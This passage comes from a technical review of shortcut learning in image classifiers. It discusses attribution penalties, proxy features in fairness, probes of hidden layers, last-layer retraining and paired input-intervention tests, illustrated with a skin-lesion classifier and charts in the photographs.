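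Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with several methods that use shortcut labels. In the table below, gDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, DI trains separate outputs for each value of the shortcut, and SUBG discards images until the groups are equal in size. The background gap is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from images mixed as in training to images where only the background is uncommon for the car. The object gap is the same measure for images where only the object is uncommon for the car.

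| Training | Accuracy on training-like mix (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both are uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| gDRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI, object labels | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DI, background labels | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
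| DI, labels for both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Training with labels for the object almost eliminated the object gap but widened the background gap by a factor of up to 3.9. Training with labels for the background had the opposite effect. SUBG's results may make the problem look worse than it is, because balancing a single shortcut leaves about 800 training images. But DI and gDRO don't discard data, and they show the same pattern. With labels for both shortcuts, DI nearly closed all the gaps, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

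Li and colleagues found similar effects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark. When they added a watermark to the test images, accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points for an ordinary network and by 36 points for one whose final layer they had trained on images with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture. These results show that suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another, but they don't show how often attribution penalties do this, because none of these methods is an attribution penalty.

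#### Lost support or greater reliance?

Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a different explanation, using a linear model with one legitimate cue and several shortcuts that are independent of each other within each class. A cue that agrees with the label with probability $q$ has strength $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The classifier is correct if the cues that favour the right answer have a greater total strength than those that favour the wrong one.

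A classifier might use a legitimate cue that is right 90% of the time, with a strength of 2.20, and two shortcuts, the object and the background, that are each right 95% of the time, with a strength of 2.94 each. If the object is misleading and the background is not, the margin is $2.20 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2.20$, and the classifier is correct. If training then removes the background's influence, the margin falls to $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.74$. The classifier is now wrong, even though its weight on the object has not changed, because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. If both shortcuts mislead, removing the background's influence improves the margin from −3.68 to −0.74.

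According to the preprint, AI tools helped formulate the claims and draft the proofs, but this result is easy to check. When cues are independent within each class, the log-odds of the label are a sum with one term per cue, and randomising one cue removes only that cue's term. The exact copy behaves differently because it adds no information and, when the label varies continuously, is not independent of $s$ within a class. Its weight therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 when the penalty removes $s$.

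The UrbanCars results fit the explanation of lost support in one respect. Accuracy on images where both cues were uncommon rose under every method in the table, whereas it would have stayed low if reliance had transferred completely. Alavi tested the idea more directly on bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Randomly swapping the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

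It is not yet known how far this applies to other networks. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for transformers with several shortcuts and describes the effects of interactions between those shortcuts as unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that common evaluations confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing these can lead the model to exploit unknown ones.

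### Why dropping a protected attribute is not enough

Fairness researchers encountered the problem of proxies when developers tried to prevent discrimination by deleting sex or race from the data. They call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any model satisfies this criterion if the protected attribute is not among its inputs, whatever the other inputs contain.

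*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes discrimination by redundant encoding, in which a practically equivalent test replaces an explicit test for group membership. Redlining, the refusal of services to particular neighbourhoods, is one example. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), location can also serve as a proxy in hiring after an employer removes gender and ethnicity from résumés. A proxy may also be a combination of inputs, such as the hundred weak copies above or browsing history, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025).

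*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which concerns a classifier for child welfare cases, warns against another check, one much like treating a near-zero attribution as proof that the model ignores a feature. Some analysts keep the protected attribute in the model and check that it is not statistically significant. But significance measures what the attribute adds to all the other variables. If those variables already reveal the attribute, it adds little, even when the decisions depend heavily on that information.

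### A definition of proxy use

The mere presence of a proxy does not show that a model uses it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use by looking inside the program that makes the decision. They split it into an intermediate computation, whose result is $U$, and the rest of the program, which receives $U$ as an input. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute $Z$ if some such split meets two conditions:

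- $U$ is a proxy for $Z$, meaning that each can be computed from the other with probability 1 in the population.
- $U$ influences the decision, meaning that changing $U$ while the other inputs stay fixed changes the output for at least one setting of those inputs.

Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that serves two mostly white and two mostly black postcode areas, and they treat postcode as a perfect indicator of race. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, they count this as proxy use, because the test "is this a white area?" is equivalent to race. If the bank lends in one white and one black area, it uses the postcode but not race. Their definition excludes this harmless case by requiring that the proxy and race can each be computed from the other. Without that requirement, the full postcode would count as a proxy because it predicts race, even though race isn't enough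 to identify the postcode. They add that almost any protected attribute can be predicted from enough inputs, so a ban on all one-way predictors would rule out most models.

For imperfect proxies they replace both conditions with scores. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the association is

$$d(U, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U, Z)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for independent variables. The influence is the probability that the decision changes when the value of $U$ from another randomly chosen person replaces the original. An analyst sets a threshold for each score. Suppose that half of all lesion photographs show a chart, half have a warm lamp, and the two agree in 90% of cases. The association is then only 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the lamp even if it determined every diagnosis.

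#### Why the definition has to look inside the program

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's input–output function can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

1. A model that responds to $Z$ as an explicit input has proxy use of $Z$.
2. Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs does not remove proxy use.
3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
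4. A model whose inputs are independent of $Z$ has no proxy use of $Z$.

A short example shows the conflict. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1, let $X$ be a copy of it, and let the model output 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. The model responds to $Z$, so it has proxy use by the first requirement. Replacing $Z$ with its prediction from $X$ gives a model that compares $X$ with itself and always outputs 0. This constant model also has proxy use by the second requirement. The third requirement then implies that a constant model whose only input is independent of $Z$ has proxy use too, which contradicts the fourth.

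Their definition avoids the contradiction by depending on how the program is written. The definition suits decision trees and linear models, whose intermediate steps are explicit. It is harder to apply to a neural network, where many units may each carry a little of the information. Datta and colleagues note that their detection algorithm can miss many proxies that each have a weak influence but matter together.

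### Does using a proxy count as using the feature?

The claim that a model ignores a feature can be true of one input coordinate even if the model can recover the feature from other inputs. In the copied-input example, the model does not use $s$, and an auditor who changes $s$ will confirm this. Such a claim can be valuable because it guarantees that the output will not change if that field contains a wrong entry, or if somebody pastes a chart into an otherwise unchanged photograph. It also roughly matches the American legal idea of disparate treatment, which concerns decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) mentions arguments for unawareness in certain scenarios.

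If the claim concerns information, the model still uses the feature. Datta and colleagues' second requirement reflects this view because it treats explicit use and use through a perfect predictor alike. On this view, shifting the weight from $s$ to $p$ changes only where the model gets the information. A developer who reports that a skin classifier "ignores the patch" usually wants to reassure a clinic that the old association between charts and benign lesions no longer affects diagnoses, but that isn't true of the copied-input model.

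Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether proxy use is wrong, because an employer or lender may have a legitimate need for a variable that correlates with race. The skin classifier raises the same issue, since some features that predict a chart may also be medically relevant.

### Finding proxies

A developer can first try to predict the marked feature from the remaining inputs. For the ISIC patches, this means covering each patch and training a second network to tell which images originally had one. The developer must also cover similar regions in images without patches, or the network could identify the patched images by the covering alone. The test should use only benign images, because every patch in the archive accompanies a benign lesion, and the network could otherwise use signs of a benign lesion to predict a patch. Always answering "no patch" is correct for 53.5% of the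 benign images. Accuracy well above this on new images means that the network can predict the patch from the rest of the photograph. Lower accuracy is weaker evidence that the patch can't be predicted, since a larger network or one trained on more data might still find the connection.

A classifier may not use a proxy even when one is available. A developer can test whether it does by changing the feature and its proxies together, or look for the feature in the hidden activations.

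Comparing the classifier's outputs with the second network's guesses takes less work but can mislead. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a prediction can be independent of the most likely value of a protected attribute without being independent of the attribute itself. Suppose that group A makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the residents of four equally large districts. The best guess is "A" for residents of the first two districts and "not A" for the others. A lender that approves everyone in the 90% and 40% districts, and no one else, approves half of the residents guessed to be in group A and half of those guessed not to be. Yet 65% of the approved residents belong to group A, compared with 35% of those refused.

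Testing inputs one at a time can also miss redundant shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, randomising one rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five training runs, while measuring the change in the logit revealed all eight. Alavi also repeats the search after each round of training. In one run on the bird photographs, the search found the watermark only after he had dealt with the background.

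Developers who know a proxy $p$ can delete it or remove only the part that the marked feature $s$ explains. If $p = s + c$, where $c$ is legitimate information independent of $s$, deleting $p$ also discards $c$. Developers can instead use $s$ to compute the best linear prediction of $p$ and subtract that prediction from $p$, which leaves exactly $c$. This subtraction requires a record of $s$ for every training example, and it removes only the linear part of the relationship between $p$ and $s$.

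## Does a feature that can be read from hidden layers count as used?

A developer who suspects proxies can look for the marked feature in the network's hidden activations, usually with a probe. This can detect a trace of the feature whether it came from the patch itself or from the tint of a lamp. But a successful probe does not show that the output depends on the feature.

### Training a probe and checking it

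To probe the lesion classifier for charts, a developer runs labelled images through the finished network and records the activations $h$ of one hidden layer for each image. The developer then fits

$$P(\text{chart} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot h + b)}}$$

by adjusting only $a$ and $b$, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If this linear probe predicts charts on new images much better than chance, the feature is linearly decodable from that layer.

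High accuracy can also come from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and compared this with a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

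| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task. But it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

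A second control is a probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang placed a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy. Probes on ELMo's two trained layers reached 97.2% and 96.6%, so most of that accuracy does not depend on what those layers learned. Similarly, a brightly coloured chart would probably remain detectable after random image filters, so a probe might find it in a network never trained on skin lesions.

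Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. A vector that identifies a word contains everything a probe needs to look up the word's tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

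The control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

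In the ISIC archive, the comparable shortcut is the diagnosis. A probe that used only the diagnosis would rank a random image with a chart above a random image without one about 60% of the time. This is another reason to test on benign images alone.

### Decodable without being used, and used without being decodable

Let the hidden state be $h = (c, s)$, where $c$ measures how benign the lesion looks and $s$ is $+1$ with a chart and $-1$ without one. Suppose $c$ does not depend on the chart and the output weights are $(1, 0)$, so the output is $c$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads $s$ without error, but switching $s$ never changes the output. The near-zero attribution is correct in this network, and the probe's success does not contradict it.

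Real networks can carry a lot of this unused information. The last hidden layer of VGG16 has 4,096 activations, and a two-class prediction depends on one weighted sum of them. Changing the activations in any of the 4,095 directions orthogonal to the weights doesn't affect the prediction. A feature may also be decodable from an early layer but disappear before the last one.

The opposite case needs a nonlinear code. Let $a$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $s$, for example according to whether the camera's flash fired. The hidden state is $(c, a, as)$, and the next layer computes

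$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + as) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a - as) - 1 = |a + as| - 1 = s .$$

The network can now add $s$ to its output. But $a$ and $as$ each average zero whether or not there is a chart, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression gives them no weight and does no better than chance. A threshold set by hand could classify three of the four combinations correctly, but logistic regression does not find it. A small nonlinear probe, or a linear probe on the next layer, would recover $s$.

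The table gives an example of all four combinations, with charts in half of the images:

| | Hidden state | Output | Accuracy of linear probe for $s$ | Change in output when $s$ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable, used | $(c, s)$ | $c + s$ | 100% | 2 |
| Decodable, unused | $(c, s)$ | $c$ | 100% | 0 |
| Not linearly decodable, used | $(c, a, as)$ | $c + \lvert a + as\rvert - 1$ | 50% | 2 |
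| Not decodable, unused | $(c)$ | $c$ | 50% | 0 |

A stronger probe would find $s$ in the third row, but no probe can recover $u$ from the earlier network that passes on only the product $uw$.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. Their best bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 91.0% accuracy, and a tuned nonlinear probe reached 92.8%. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract everything ELMo encodes about syntax. However, the nonlinear probe was less selective (3.0 against 7.9), so memorisation may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether ELMo uses the extra information.

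### Evidence that unneeded features stay decodable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the models' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one recurrent model the probe reached 82.79%, compared with 82.93% when the same model was trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs. Repeating the experiment with subject number and object number gave similar results.

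Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures for tense fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. They were still close to each other and above the 50% expected from random guessing.

This experiment shows that the training task did not require tense, but not that the finished model is invariant to tense, because a model trained only on the past tense can respond to the present tense in any way without raising its training loss. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues comes closer to showing invariance. They built strings of the letters $a$ and $b$, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a $c$ into a random half of the strings. A model whose answers depended on the $c$ would make errors in training. A probe nevertheless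 detected the $c$ well above chance. Models with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but stored less about the $c$, which suggests that models with spare capacity tend to store more information that the task doesn't require.

#### Retraining only the last layer

A more direct demonstration keeps the hidden layers fixed and changes how the output is computed from them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. They call this deep feature reweighting.

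| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before (%) | Worst-group accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The hidden layers are identical before and after the change, so a probe for the background would have exactly the same accuracy on both versions of the bird classifier, although one depends on the background far more than the other. Any other measure computed only from the hidden layers would also be the same for both. On data like the training set, where the background is informative, the change lowered mean accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

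Kirichenko and colleagues probed a network for the legitimate feature instead of the shortcut. They joined two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture below, and made the two halves always agree in training. When the halves disagreed, the network classified by the top half, so it got every image in its worst group wrong. A linear probe could still read the lower half accurately when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, though much less accurately when it showed a car or a truck. So a feature can be readable from a network's hidden layers even when it does not determine the predicted class.

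Retraining the last layer does not always stop the model from relying on the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The hidden layer still encodes the shortcut, so the new output layer can give it weight again.

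### What remains inside a network after an input penalty?

For attribution penalties, the closest evidence concerns the strength of hidden activations. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) claim that penalties on input gradients can let a shortcut re-emerge in the deeper layers of a convolutional network. They added short text tags that revealed the label to the corners of X-rays from two datasets, one with 5,232 chest images of children with and without pneumonia and the other with 8,260 knee images covering five grades of osteoarthritis.

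Their alternative, the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP), acts on hidden layers. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, so the developer can shrink the mask to the size of each layer and penalise the activations beneath it:

$$L_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j} M^l_{ij}\,A^l_{ij},$$

where $M^l$ is the resized mask for layer $l$ and $A^l_{ij}$ is the sum of all ReLU activations at position $(i,j)$. The penalty needs no second derivatives, and a ResNet-18 trained about three times as fast with it as with the gradient penalty. Zhang and colleagues also argue that it pushes input gradients to zero, because a ReLU unit that is off has zero slope. But a unit that is off on every training image can switch on for other inputs, so this argument is as local as the one for gradient penalties.

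An extended version of the paper (2023) reports the share of the tag's pixels that fall in the strongest quarter of a map. If the tag had no special effect, about 25% of its pixels would fall there. The table shows the results for VGG-16 on the knee images, with error measured as the average distance from the correct grade.

| Training | Tag in strongest input gradients (%) | Tag in strongest activations, last measured layer (%) | Error, tags as in training | Error, tags shuffled |
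|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without tags | 1 | 2 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Tagged images, no penalty | 66 | 100 | 0.000 | 1.587 |
| Tagged images, gradient penalty | 2 | 100 | 0.275 | 1.167 |
| Tagged images, TAP | 7 | 6 | 0.399 | 0.587 |

The gradient-penalised network, a trained medical classifier, has input gradients almost like those of the network that never trained on a tag. But its error quadruples when the tags stop matching the labels, so it still uses the shortcut. Here, the activations of the last measured layer were a better sign of that use than the input gradients.

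The tag's overlap was 99% or 100% of the possible maximum in all four measured layers of this network, so "re-emerge" is not quite the right word for a signal that was present throughout. Strong activations in the earlier layers are poor evidence that a network uses the tag. In the network trained without tags, the overlap was 99% or more in the first three measured layers and 2% in the last, and shuffling the tags did not change its error. The TAP-trained DenseNet-121 had an overlap of 99% in its third measured layer and 0% in its fourth, and shuffling raised its error only from 0.597 to 0.623.

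The comparison is harder to interpret for some other networks. On the chest images, tuning selected a gradient penalty weight of only $10^{-7}$ for DenseNet-121. Its results almost match those of the unpenalised network, so they show little about what an effective penalty would do. The paper also defines the gradient penalty using a sum of the network's outputs, whereas Ross and colleagues sum log-probabilities. If the outputs are logits, gradients of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, which may partly explain why the penalty failed.

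TAP did not perform best in every test. With shuffled shortcuts, the gradient penalty was slightly better on handwritten digits (98.7% against 97.9%) and on the chest images with VGG-16. The error of a TAP-trained DenseNet-121 on the knee images rose from 0.530 to 0.845 when the artefact was a stripe instead of text. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weights using validation images with altered tags. A developer who has only the original data would have to create such images first.

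The overlap measure locates strong activations, but unlike a probe, it does not test whether different tags produce different patterns. Weak activations can also carry information. Zhang and colleagues ran no probe for the tags, so their results do not show how well the tag could be decoded after either penalty.

### Separating the label from the confounder

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, try to remove the shortcut from the hidden representation with a penalty on explanations. They train two networks side by side. One predicts the label, such as the type of bird, and the other predicts the confounder, such as the background. For each image they draw a GradCAM map from the last convolutional block of both networks and penalise the similarity $S$ of the two maps:

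$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{confounder}} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, S(\text{map}_{\text{label}}, \text{map}_{\text{confounder}}).$$

The method needs a confounder label for every training image but no masks. But the similarity term updates both networks, so their maps can also separate because the confounder network's map shifts to another part of the background.

Spawrious is a set of generated dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing. On its hardest version, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 55.4% for the best competing method. Each method was trained three times, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. On Waterbirds, the method beat the reweighting method gDRO by 1.5 points, and on CelebA the two tied.

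Much of the benefit may come from Medina and colleagues' sampling, which drew equally from every combination of label and confounder. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, one version of eX2L had a worst-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with this sampling and 53.4% with random sampling. In the main comparisons, ordinary training used random sampling, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

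The eX2L paper compares the average hidden-layer activations for land and water backgrounds. The distance between these averages, measured by linear maximum mean discrepancy, was 143.89 after ordinary training, 128.38 after gDRO and 20.24 after eX2L. The paper suggests that the network trained with eX2L has discarded the confounder. Two-dimensional plots of its activations show the backgrounds intermixed.

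A feature can still be decodable when the group averages are closer together. If the averages differ by 0.1 along some direction and each group varies by only 0.01 along it, a linear probe will separate the groups almost perfectly. Even if the averages were identical, the feature could be encoded nonlinearly, as in $(a, as)$, and a direction that a probe would find might not be visible in a two-dimensional plot. A probe for the background, with the controls described above, would test the claim better, but Medina and colleagues do not report one.

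The approach also depends on the confounder occupying its own region of the image. Medina and colleagues found that hair colour and gender occupy overlapping regions of a face, where a strict pixel-by-pixel penalty did worse than a softer one. Neither separating the maps nor masking pixels could isolate the tint of a warm lamp, because the tint has no region of its own.

### Why an unused feature can still matter

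Ravichander and colleagues consider probes appropriate when someone will reuse a representation for another task. In the network with hidden state $(c, s)$, only the zero in the output weights $(1, 0)$ keeps the chart out of the prediction. If another hospital keeps the hidden layers and trains a new output layer, that weight may no longer be zero, and the chart could then affect the prediction.

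Suppose that in the new hospital's data $c$ points to the correct label 80% of the time and $s$ does so 95% of the time, independently within each class. The new layer gives each cue a strength of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.39 for $c$ and 2.94 for $s$, so it follows the chart whenever the two disagree. It is 95% accurate on data like its training set, but wrong on every image with a misleading chart. The original attribution penalty does not prevent this, because it constrained only the old output.

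A new output layer can use only the information in the last hidden layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images in which shape and texture point to different classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Fine-tuning the entire network can recover a feature from an early layer even if the last hidden layer no longer carries it. A developer who plans to fine-tune the lesion classifier should therefore probe the early layers too, including the frozen VGG16 layers that Rieger and colleagues' penalty could not change.

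## How do input interventions test whether a model ignores a feature?

An input intervention directly tests whether a classifier's output depends on a chart, while attributions and probes give only indirect evidence. The developer changes the chart in an image, leaves the rest of the image alone, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs. The developer doesn't need gradients, hidden activations or the correct diagnosis, because the test only compares two outputs of the same classifier.

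### The paired test

1. State the range of values that the feature may take and the population of examples. For the lesion classifier, the range could be bare skin and charts of every colour in the archive, and the population could be all lesions that one hospital photographs in a year, including malignant ones.
2. Draw a sample from this population and make a second version of each example in which only the marked feature differs.
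3. Run the finished model on both versions and record the predicted class, the probability and the logit.
4. Report the mean absolute change, the share of flipped decisions and the largest change found, both overall and for each group of examples.

If $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of malignancy, $x_i$ an original image and $x_i'$ its altered version, then

$$\text{mean absolute change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p(x_i') - p(x_i)|, \qquad \text{largest change} = \max_i |p(x_i') - p(x_i)| .$$

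The share of flipped decisions is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different predicted classes.

Any one of these figures can make an effect look small. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the charts in benign test images, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of them, by 0.268 on average, but only 21.1% crossed the classifier's threshold of 0.4 and changed label. A low mean can also hide rare large effects. If one image in a hundred changes by 0.9 and the others not at all, the mean is 0.009. The logit is useful near probabilities of 0 and 1, where even a large change in the logit barely moves the probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in the logit.

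The share of predictions that flip also needs a clear denominator. When Nauta and colleagues pasted a chart into malignant images, the classifier's label changed from "malignant" to "benign" for 69.5% of all the malignant images, or about 78% of the 88.6% that it had labelled correctly. They report the 69.5% as a share of the correctly labelled images, but it equals the whole fall in sensitivity, which is measured over all malignant images.

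### Why signed means mislead

Suppose that adding a chart raises the predicted probability of malignancy from 0.35 to 0.65 in half of the images and lowers it from 0.65 to 0.35 in the other half. The signed changes average to zero, but the mean absolute change is 0.3, and every decision flips at a threshold of 0.5.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) report figures that show the same cancellation in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. They trained classifiers on medical images in which treatment devices or rulers could serve as shortcuts. One such device was a pacemaker in chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. Each task had three training sets, in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the positive images contained the shortcut. Half of the test images had the shortcut, and the researchers used a generative model to remove it from those images and add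 it to the others. In the table, a signed change is positive if the classifier gave the original image a higher probability of disease than the altered one.

| Shortcut | Positive training images with shortcut | Mean absolute change | Signed change, shortcut removed | Signed change, shortcut added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
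| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ruler beside skin lesion | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Ruler beside skin lesion | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Ruler beside skin lesion | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

For the most biased pacemaker classifier, the signed mean over the whole test set is 0.07, although the mean absolute change is 0.36. Always subtracting the output without the pacemaker from the output with it avoids this cancellation and gives a mean of 0.33. Changes can still cancel if the feature has opposite effects in different cases. In the earlier model $x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2$, adding a chart raises the output by 5 for a lesion that looks malignant and lowers it by 5 for one that looks benign.

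Absolute changes have the opposite weakness, because random disturbances from the editing do not cancel out. The mean absolute change was 0.12 for the pacemaker classifier with balanced training data and only slightly higher, 0.15, for the one trained at 75%. When the pacemaker was removed, the signed changes separated the two much better, with 0.14 against −0.01. A report should therefore give both absolute and signed changes for each group.

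The chest drain results also show why a test should both add and remove the feature. Removing the drain changed the most biased classifier's output by only 0.04 on average, while adding one changed it by 0.22. A test that only removed drains would have made this classifier look almost independent of them. Removal may have had a small effect because the generator left traces of the drains, or because other signs of treatment in the same images supported the prediction.

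### What else does the intervention change?

Every way of changing a feature has side effects. If a side effect changes the output, the model can appear to use a feature it ignores. The model can also appear to ignore a feature it uses if the altered example still contains the feature's information, or if the test leaves out the feature values that affect the output.

| Method | Side effect | Source of false alarms | Source of false reassurance |
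|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking | Adds a flat shape with sharp edges | The model reacts to the unfamiliar shape | The shape resembles another chart |
| Noise | Adds texture | The model is sensitive to noise anywhere | A chart stays recognisable under weak noise |
| Resampling from other examples | Breaks links with other inputs | Some combinations are impossible | Many draws return the original value |
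| Painting over | Invents new skin | The new skin hides part of the lesion | Traces of the chart remain |
| Pasting in | Covers skin and adds edges | The object hides the lesion or looks unfamiliar | The pasted charts differ from real ones |
| Generated images | May change other features too | Signs of disease change with the device | The device remains partly visible |
| Word swaps | Change grammar, meaning or word frequency | The new sentence is odd or deserves another label | Other words still reveal the feature |

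#### Blanking, noise and resampling

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how blanking out parts of an image affects networks trained on ImageNet. When squares in a photograph of a flatworm were blacked out, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of squares. Over many images, its predictions changed rapidly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, so the black squares themselves probably caused most of these changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the original ones.

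Vision transformers offer a cleaner way to remove part of an image. They turn each square of the image into a vector, called a token, so a developer can leave out the unwanted squares' tokens without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer then kept its predictions much longer as more squares were removed. Training the ResNet on images with half of the squares missing also reduced the problem, but this produces a different network, so it cannot test one that is already trained. Leaving out tokens tests only the effect of removing a chart, not of changing its colour.

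A less conspicuous fill colour can help. Heo and colleagues tested plant leaf classifiers by replacing the laboratory background with the average colour of all training pixels, which they chose to avoid a shift in pixel values. They got similar results when they added noise to the background instead. A classifier could still respond differently to backgrounds with shadows, soil or other leaves.

Resampling uses only values that occur in real examples. In a table of data, the developer replaces the marked entry with the entry from another row. The new value can match the old one, which makes the measured effect too small. About 46% of the benign ISIC images contain a chart, so a random draw from these images leaves the chart's presence unchanged about half of the time. A classifier that flips whenever a chart appears or disappears would flip in only about half of the pairs. For a feature present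 in 5% of examples, the figure would be 9.5%. The developer should therefore count only pairs in which the value changed.

#### Painting over, pasting and generating

Nauta and colleagues removed charts with an inpainting model, a network that fills a masked region with plausible pixels. They trained it only on images without charts, so it learned to fill in skin. They also enlarged the masks, because the inpainting model could have used a leftover strip of colour to restore the chart. In the insertion test, they discarded images in which the pasted chart overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

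They checked the side effects of inpainting by filling random ellipses in images that had no chart. Most predictions barely changed, but sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870. Many of the largest changes came from ellipses that covered part of the lesion. A few came from ellipses over ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions and may be another shortcut.

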